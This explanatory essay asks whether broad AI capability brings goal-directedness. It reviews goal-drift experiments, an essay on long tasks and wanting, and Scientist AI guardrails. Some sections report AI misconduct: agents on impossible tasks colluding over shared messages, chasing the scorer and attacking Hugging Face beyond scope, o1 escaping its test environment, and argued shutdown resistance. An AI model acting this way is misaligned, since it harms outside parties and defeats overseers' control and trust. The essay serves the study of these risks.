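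The agents seem to have drifted because they copied the pattern of their own past replies, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. When Arike and colleagues replaced those replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. The instruction's distance back in the record does not seem to explain most of the drift, which was much lower in nearly all cases when they instead replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length.

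### Changing one part at a time

Newer models are much steadier, but their steadiness depends on the record. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation ten times each with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted from the profit goal in 30 quarters under pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini after that older model had drifted for 30 quarters. The comparisons show that each part of π(a | g, h) matters:

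| What changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Weights and written task | Qwen3-235B keeps to the goal with its own record, but drifts further and further after taking over from GPT-4o-mini |
| The weights | Record and written task | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently return to the goal, while Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning don't |
| The written task | Weights and record | GPT-5-mini returns completely only if the prompt says that it must also reinvest the money in existing stocks |

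The last result suggests that some apparent drift is a misunderstanding of the goal. GPT-5-mini could pursue the goal, but the weaker prompt did not make clear how much of the money the goal covered.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters, leaving the agent's own record in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit for the remaining ten quarters. If we treat each quarter as one choice between two groups of stocks, an agent that pursues profit in all 25 quarters has a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of 17.3 nats toward profit and 0.5 toward the goal currently in the prompt. An agent that switches has 0.5 nats toward profit and 17.3 toward the goal currently in the prompt.

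The agent that doesn't switch looks very goal-directed, but it is pursuing a goal that the user has withdrawn. It probably continues because of its record of 15 profitable quarters, though ruling out a preference for profit would require running the two phases in the opposite order as well. Menon and colleagues repeated the test in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited record depended strongly on the environment, so it may be smaller or larger in other settings.

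### Whether errors on long tasks are random or systematic

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail on longer tasks because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they behave inconsistently. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each question and divided the error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

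For coding tasks, they used a set of automatic tests and measured the squared distance from passing all of them. If the model passes a given test with probability p, its error on that test is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where the first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Take a task with two tests. A model that always passes the first and always fails the second has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that passes each test half the time has the same average score, but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

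Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions, across multiple-choice questions, coding and safety questionnaires. Longer tasks are usually harder, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were at least as incoherent, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent can't usually average actions in the world, because it can't go back and start again.

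Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced systems will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that only a vanishingly small share of possible systems of this general type optimise one fixed quantity, so we shouldn't expect a model to do so without considerable effort. This means that goal-directedness needs a cause, and training models to finish tasks is one candidate. Training can produce very rare kinds of system, as when self-play produces programs that play good chess, which are also a tiny share of possible programs.

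Error-incoherence is also weaker evidence about a model's aim than their conclusion suggests. An archer whose arrows land all around the bullseye is aiming at it, and her misses are almost pure variance. High error-incoherence is therefore evidence against a stable wrong goal, but a model that aims strongly at the right goal with unreliable skill could also show it. Low error-incoherence is ambiguous too, because a model that always fails the same test may be unable to pass it.

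The experiments used tasks with clear, correct targets. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing in training. A long record can also make errors systematic, as it did for the trading agents that kept pursuing profit after the prompt changed.

### Winning at chess by other means

Suppose a person tells a language model to beat a strong chess engine and lets it run commands on the computer running the game. Another engine in its place would compare only legal moves, but the language model can also represent the file that stores the position, the program that plays the other side and the person who will read the result. If it works out that it can't win by playing well, it could still make the record show a win by changing one of these.

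Such an attempt would show that the model has more options than an engine, not that it aims at winning more strongly. The wording of the task also matters more for the model. "Win the game" doesn't mention the rules, but a model that follows the instruction to "play by the rules and try to win" won't tamper.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Something similar happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Instead, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI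 examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

According to an estimate in METR's report, 30 to 40% of ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in. The developers hadn't intended this. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated, but some agents, usually those with impossible tasks, noticed others' activity while looking for a way to cheat through a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents went on to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, many about how to get a passing score anyway.

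The attack grew out of this search. METR had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, the program that would grade them. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they found that the labelling model was often unreliable elsewhere.

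The goal of solving the task as instructed predicts this behaviour poorly. The instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified weakness, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. The goal of getting a passing score predicts much more of what they did. Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, and a system that aimed only to find the answers would have stopped then. The agents kept working because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would also read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

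Some agents also weighed the means against the end, much as a search does. One gave up an experiment that would have helped the others learn more about the scorer, because it judged that the risk to its own submission outweighed the benefit. Others accepted such risks. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early for an experiment after others pressed it to, because it reasoned that its own chances were probably already close to zero. Helping other agents appeared as a motive in 21 of the 100 labelled cases. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain some of this.

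*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. These agents had drifted by this definition, because they sacrificed their own scores to learn about the scorer. An agent can drift in this sense and still be very persistent.

The case is weaker evidence of efficient pursuit. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. During the period METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much was a distraction. Agents also joined partly because others had. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined the attack, and one reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.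 The trading agents similarly continued another model's drift, but here the influence came from messages and the agents knew they had left their task.

The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of the others never found the messages, so their behaviour can't show whether they would have joined.

### How much the loop adds

Several things made the Hugging Face agents persistent. OpenAI's budgets let many of them run for days, and their task was impossible, so they never reached a success at which they could stop. The messages served as shared memory, so a goal could outlast the run it began in. One agent near the end of its budget passed its findings to another with the same task and far more budget left. When many runs ended on 12 July, the attack lost most of its momentum.

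The weights probably also mattered. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. That share alone doesn't show that the internal model was more inclined to join, because it also depends on how many agents ran on each model overall. The trading experiments are better evidence that weights matter, since models reacted very differently to the same task and record.

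A loop therefore adds a good deal of goal-directedness, measured against the task as the agent understands it. The agent keeps comparing results with the task, changes its approach when one fails and, if its capabilities are broad enough, looks for methods that nobody had in mind. Everitt and colleagues' assistants, which often stopped measuring blocks too early, did much less of this. But the goal still comes from the text, and a changed prompt, another model's record or a stream of messages can redirect many agents. During a run, the long-task agent belongs in the cell for broad and strongly goal-directed systems, but the same weights may pursue the opposite goal in the next run.

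## Does broad capability bring goal-directedness with it?

Agents built for long tasks are both broadly capable and strongly goal-directed, but developers deliberately build in much of that goal-directedness, so these agents alone can't show whether broad capability produces it when nobody adds it. People who think it does have argued from the nature of long tasks, competition and the theory of rational choice. The case against them starts with evidence from existing AI systems.

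### Systems that have one property without the other

1. Chess and Go engines aim strongly at winning, but they can do nothing outside their game.
2. Base models can do a great many things, but they don't aim at one outcome across all of them.
3. Such engines couldn't exist if goal-directedness entailed breadth, and such base models couldn't exist if breadth entailed goal-directedness.
4. So neither property entails the other.

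A broadly capable base model without a stable aim would show that broad capability doesn't entail goal-directedness. Breadth could still make goal-directedness likely, just as smoking causes most cases of lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. A few base models without a stable aim would be little evidence against this.

These systems also have only the capabilities that developers have reached so far. Base models are weak at long tasks, where small mistakes accumulate and text prediction hasn't taught them to recover from their own errors. If breadth were measured on week-long projects, a base model would look narrow. The systems that do best on such projects are long-task agents, which pursue a goal while they work. The evidence from engines and base models is therefore consistent with the view that breadth and goal-directedness become linked only when systems can handle projects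 of that length.

The claim that base models are only weakly goal-directed also depends on the target. If the target is success in as many environments as possible, any broad and capable system looks goal-directed, as in the ten-environment example. The claim holds only when the target is a fixed outcome outside the model's text, such as getting a road built. Most worries about advanced AI concern targets of that kind, so the argument is still relevant to them.

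### Long tasks and steering

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, argues directly for a link. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he claims that AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires are more or less the same fact. By his definition, an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say this of an ordinary blender, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

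His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reaching a distant result in the real world means overcoming obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. A system that wandered off toward something else after each obstacle would rarely get there.
3. So a system that reliably completes long tasks keeps steering back toward some result, and in that sense wants it.
4. That result need not be the one its developers trained it on or its users asked for.
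5. An attempt to shut the system down is one more obstacle, which a capable enough system will find a way around.

The claim about obstacles is hard to dispute. Even ten experiments with three possible results each can turn out in 59,049 ways, so a researcher can't write down in advance what to do in every case. Something has to react to the results as they come in. One commenter on the essay asks why this couldn't be done by asking the system "Which action would maximise X?" at every step. A scaffold does almost exactly this. The goal-directed behaviour then comes from the model and the loop together, and changing the question would direct it at a different goal.

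Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, makes the most important objection in the same discussion. A system that is good at working out which action would produce the most X doesn't necessarily want X. To tell whether it does, we also need to know whether it still works toward X when someone asks it about Y. If a new prompt gives it a new goal, its users can control what it wants, but arguments about AI risk usually depend on users not having that control.

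Soares's reasoning supports the claim that a system steers toward some result in every long task it completes, but it doesn't follow that the result is the same in every task. In Menon and colleagues' trading simulation, for example, GPT-5.1 held firmly to its profit goal but dropped it as soon as the prompt changed, though not every model did. A system can therefore pursue a goal persistently during a task even when that goal comes from the prompt.

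Soares uses human evolution to show that a system's target can differ from its training target. In his account, early humans behaved as if they were maximising their number of descendants, but their invention of birth control showed that they had been pursuing food, warmth and admiration. A commenter doubts that careful observers would have been fooled, since an Egyptian medical text from around 1850 BCE already contains contraceptive recipes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are better evidence for the claim, since they pursued a passing score instead of the task as instructed, although even that goal came from the task they were given.

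To resist shutdown, a persistent system must also be able to represent its own shutdown and have a reason to resist it. A chess engine can't represent its shutdown, and the Hugging Face agent that agreed to end its run early apparently had no reason to resist. One commenter uses engines to pose a dilemma for Soares. If an engine wants to win, we can infer little about how a system will behave in the real world from the fact that it wants something, and if it doesn't, then long-term planning doesn't require wanting. Soares does think an engine wants to win in a limited sense, so he has to accept that wanting alone doesn't lead to resistance.

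A later review under Soares's essay accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but lists three ways the outcome might still be safe. An AI could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, with integrity taking priority when the two conflict. Its desire to finish the task could work in a way that doesn't make turning against people attractive to it in new situations. Or developers could choose not to build systems that complete long tasks on their own.

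There is also some statistical evidence that adaptability and success on longer tasks are correlated. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* used simple generated tests for persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Results on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with results on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This fits Soares's account, but generally more capable models should do better on both, which would produce a high correlation even if steering played no special part.

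One commenter made a prediction that could help settle the dispute. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges who didn't know the author would prefer, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. He expected AI to manage such long tasks without a goal that persisted across situations. Others replied that he hadn't said how to tell whether the AI was still a mere tool, which was what they disagreed about. A researcher could test this by asking the AI for a cookbook halfway through the novel. If it simply starts on the recipes, it never had a lasting aim to finish the story.

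### Why competition might favour systems that act

Even if long tasks don't require a stable aim, developers might build one in because it is profitable. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) compares tools, which only answer questions, with agents, which act. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool, used Google Maps as his example. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent could do the same calculation and then drive the car.

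Gwern, an independent writer, argues that this arrangement won't last:

1. Systems that act are worth more to their users, because waiting for a person to approve each step costs time and money.
2. Systems that choose their own data and computation also become more capable than systems that only answer.
3. Companies and armies with the better systems outcompete the rest.
4. So agents will tend to replace tools, even if tools are safer.

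As AI gets faster, waiting for a person takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a program takes one second to make a trading decision and its human supervisor takes another second. Making the program a hundred times faster cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1.01, and 99% of that is the supervisor's time. However fast the program becomes, the whole process can never be more than twice as fast as it was at the start. Human supervisors can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and an engine play as a team, the person at first improved the engine's play. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

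Choosing its own data can help a system learn. For example, a line from 0 to 1 might have a hidden boundary, with blue points below it and red points above. A program that receives the colours of random points needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate the boundary to within 0.001, but one that picks its own points needs only about ten, because it can check the middle of the remaining interval each time. Gwern gives AlphaGo as an example on a much larger scale. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after it practised against itself.

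Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. The agent can always choose to only answer, so it matches the tool when actions don't help and does better when they do. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and the agents developers train may fall short of that ideal.

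Whether these gains bring goal-directedness depends on what counts as an action. Gwern's examples include attention, by which a network weights some parts of its input more heavily than others. But today's base models use attention throughout, and they have no stable aim in the world. The program that looks for the boundary has an aim only in the sense that it searches for one. So a system can select its own computation or data, and gain from it, without pursuing an outcome of its own.

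*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason why tools might not remain tools. If a user asks a tool AI for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they control, the best plan may be to let the AI act, since it is one of those resources. The argument is plausible, but the AI becomes an agent only if the user follows the advice.

### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued instead in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might design a chip, another test the design and a third look for security flaws. Together they could cover as wide a range of tasks as any single agent, though none of them would pursue a long-term goal. Gwern describes Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will win economically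 despite the benefits of agency.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later statement in which Drexler says he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted. He didn't claim that agents were harmless or that nobody would build them. The piece also argues that anyone who had safe tools could probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents, so a world of services would still need a way to prevent this.

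Developers have since built something in between, though they do sell systems that act, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, says that AI companies are making their products more agentic because users want it. It also claims that training for effectiveness makes AI more driven, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. The incident supports the claim, but one incident can't show how strong the tendency is or how it grows with training.

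Gwern expected systems that learn from a fixed dataset to fall behind, but such training has been very productive. Base models got their broad abilities by predicting text they did not choose. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made a model use skills that the base model already had. Today's agents are therefore built largely on tool-like training, with training to complete tasks added later.

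Drexler's picture fits the way people use these agents better than it fits the models inside them. A typical run has one task and a fixed budget, much like a service, but the same general model does all the tasks. Limiting each run isn't enough if the runs can influence each other, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

### Consistency and exploitation

Another argument tries to derive goals from rationality alone:

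1. If a system's preferences are inconsistent, others can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. Capable systems will avoid such losses.
3. So a capable system will have consistent preferences, which a utility function can describe.
4. A system whose choices fit a utility function pursues whatever that function values.
5. So capable systems pursue goals.

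Suppose a system prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit it prefers. If it starts with the apple, a trader can offer it the cherry, then the banana, then the apple again. The system now has the same apple and three cents less. The trader can repeat this until the system's money runs out.

Shah replies that a system can fit a utility function without pursuing a goal, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Shah expects goal-directed behaviour from a system that explicitly computes the value of outcomes and picks the best, since a function that can be written out in a program is probably fairly simple. But the theorems about consistent choice don't imply that a capable system contains such a function.

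A system that avoids losses need not have a utility function either. Suppose a system has no preference between a trip to Rome and a trip to Oslo, and still has none if the Rome trip costs ten dollars more, but prefers the cheaper Rome trip to the more expensive one. No utility function can describe these preferences, because Oslo would have to be worth exactly as much as both Rome trips. A trader might try to swap the system's cheaper Rome trip for Oslo, and then Oslo for the more expensive Rome trip. The system can avoid this loss without acquiring a utility function by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up.

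Whether an outcome counts as a loss also depends on what one assumes the system cares about. Two managers might keep asking an assistant to move a meeting back and forth, and the company pays a cancellation fee each time. The fees are a loss if the assistant aims to save the company money, but not if it aims to carry out each request. Richard Ngo made a similar argument in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Mathematical results about consistency are useful for understanding real behaviour only after someone has decided which preferences are relevant.

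Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that the theorems reveal little about what a system has learned, since one can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that chooses every action at random. They also say that current agents don't satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that cyclic preferences became rare among the largest models they tested, but the absence of cycles is only one of the axioms.

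The pressure toward consistency is also narrower than the argument requires. Training on finished tasks corrects inconsistencies that make tasks fail, but it doesn't stop a system from helping one user raise a price and another lower it, because both users get what they asked for.

### Agents that must contain a model of their world

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead assume that an agent is competent, without assuming that it is rational, and ask what it must know. The agent receives a goal as part of its input, as an assistant does. A goal can be a state to reach, a sequence of such states, or a choice between sequences. For instance, someone could ask a maintenance robot to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

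Their theorem has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
2. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.
3. Then an observer who sees only how the agent responds to different goals can estimate each of these transition probabilities P with an error of at most

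√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table uses the example of a door that opens on 30% of pushes. It gives the largest possible error in an observer's estimate of that rate, for agents of different quality.

| Greatest depth of goal | Agent has at least 90% of the best possible chance | Agent has at least 10% of the best possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | 4.8 percentage points | 14.5 percentage points |
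| 2,001 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 20,001 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Even an agent that often fails must encode accurate transition probabilities if it retains some fraction of the best possible success on very deep goals. Rare transitions are an exception because the error can be large compared with a very small probability, so an agent may never have learned about them.

The proof works by offering the agent choices that are really questions about the door:

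1. Give the agent an either-or goal. It can start with a step to the left, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times. Or it can start with a step to the right, then push it 100 times and have it open more than k times.
2. Watch only the first step. The agent can't affect how often the door opens, so a good agent picks the side that is more likely to succeed.
3. Repeat with every k from 0 to 100, and note where the agent switches from right to left.
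4. Divide that k by 100 to estimate the probability that the door opens.

For the 30% door, the chance of at most 29 openings is 46%, and the chance of at most 30 is 55%. An ideal agent therefore steps right up to k = 29 and left from k = 30, which gives an estimate of 0.30. Even an agent that achieves only half of the best possible chance of success has to step right up to k = 27 and left from k = 32, so its first step to the left gives an estimate between 0.28 and 0.32.

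Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's second premise, but the average error of the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result doesn't extend to agents that are optimized only for the next state. For example, an agent choosing the door more likely to open only has to identify which of two probabilities is higher, not their values. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing that narrows down the individual probabilities.

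*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that agents can observe only in part. For the theorem to apply, an agent that may choose at random has to achieve more than half of the best possible chance of success, because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or goal and then pursued its pick perfectly would achieve at least half without revealing anything about the door. Cifuentes also shows that a smaller set of goals, each with only two alternatives, is enough.

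In the theorem, a "world model" is a set of approximate transition probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and also covers learned simulators and systems that generate video. The theorem implies that a system able to reach many goals can also predict what actions will do. It doesn't imply that a system containing a world model must pursue goals. A weather model, for example, predicts storms without steering them. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

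They describe their result as one of three ways to work out a missing piece from the other two:

| Known | Worked out | Method |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goal | World model | Richens and colleagues' procedure |

No row in the table derives a goal from a world model alone. The theorem also assumes an agent that pursues whichever goal it is given, including opposite goals on different occasions, so it gives no reason to expect a stable aim. The theorem still matters to anyone worried about goals. Planning turns a good world model into a good policy for any goal someone adds, so a capable predictor with no aim may be only a short step from a capable agent.

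### A capable predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks researchers should build predictors of this kind deliberately. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. They divide dangerous agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances.

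It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. In symbols,

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) P(Y | X, T)

where the sum runs over the theories T. Suppose that an agent proposes to release a new chemical. One theory, with a probability of 0.7, implies a 1% risk of serious harm, and another, with a probability of 0.3, implies a 40% risk. The combined risk is 0.007 + 0.12 = 12.7%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would stop the release, although the more probable theory alone would have allowed it. Bengio and colleagues want to build such guardrails for other companies' agents in the short term by further training existing models, and to train Scientist AI from scratch later.

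Several design features are meant to prevent the system from having goals. The inference machine carries nothing over from one question to the next. Each question has a single correct probability, given the world model, so a perfectly trained system cannot slant its answers to influence anyone. The system also estimates whether a statement is true, which a base model doesn't distinguish from whether somebody would write it. When a forecast might change what it predicts, as in an election, users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

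The most practical objection, which Bengio and colleagues concede, is that a user can turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user asks what to do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. A long-task agent runs the same loop, with an assistant in place of Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues propose to prevent this with guardrails, security and laws, so safety would depend partly on the people who control access.

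A deeper worry is that a good enough predictor may need an agent inside it. Commenters on Soares's essay discuss an oracle that designs a fusion power plant. To produce a working design, it has to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans, much as an agent would, only in simulation. One commenter conjectures that any simulator of a planner must contain something equivalent to a planner. Bengio and colleagues reply that modelling agents doesn't require being one. Base models partly support this, since they can write a scheming villain without pursuing his scheme. But the plans they write are relatively short, and it is an open question whether a system that could design a power plant could also model agents without being one.

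The guarantee of a single correct answer also holds only if training is perfect. A real network will approximate the right probabilities, and its errors could in principle favour some outcomes over others. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to reduce these errors, whereas they see evidence that more computing power makes current systems more prone to deception. If they are right, developers would no longer have to choose between a more capable system and a safer one.

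Predictors also face competition from agents. If Gwern is right, a predictor that can't gather its own data will learn more slowly than an agent that can. Bengio and colleagues answer that a person could also use the predictor's probabilities to choose the most informative experiment, then carry it out. That would recover some of the agent's advantage, but it would still be slower than a system that runs its own experiments.

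The 2025 paper sets out only a research plan, and much of the field has been moving toward building agents instead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, published in October 2026, discusses world models mainly as a way to build agents that act across many tasks. The guardrail is the part of the plan that best fits this direction, because it needs only an agent to supervise and a developer willing to let it block the agent's actions.
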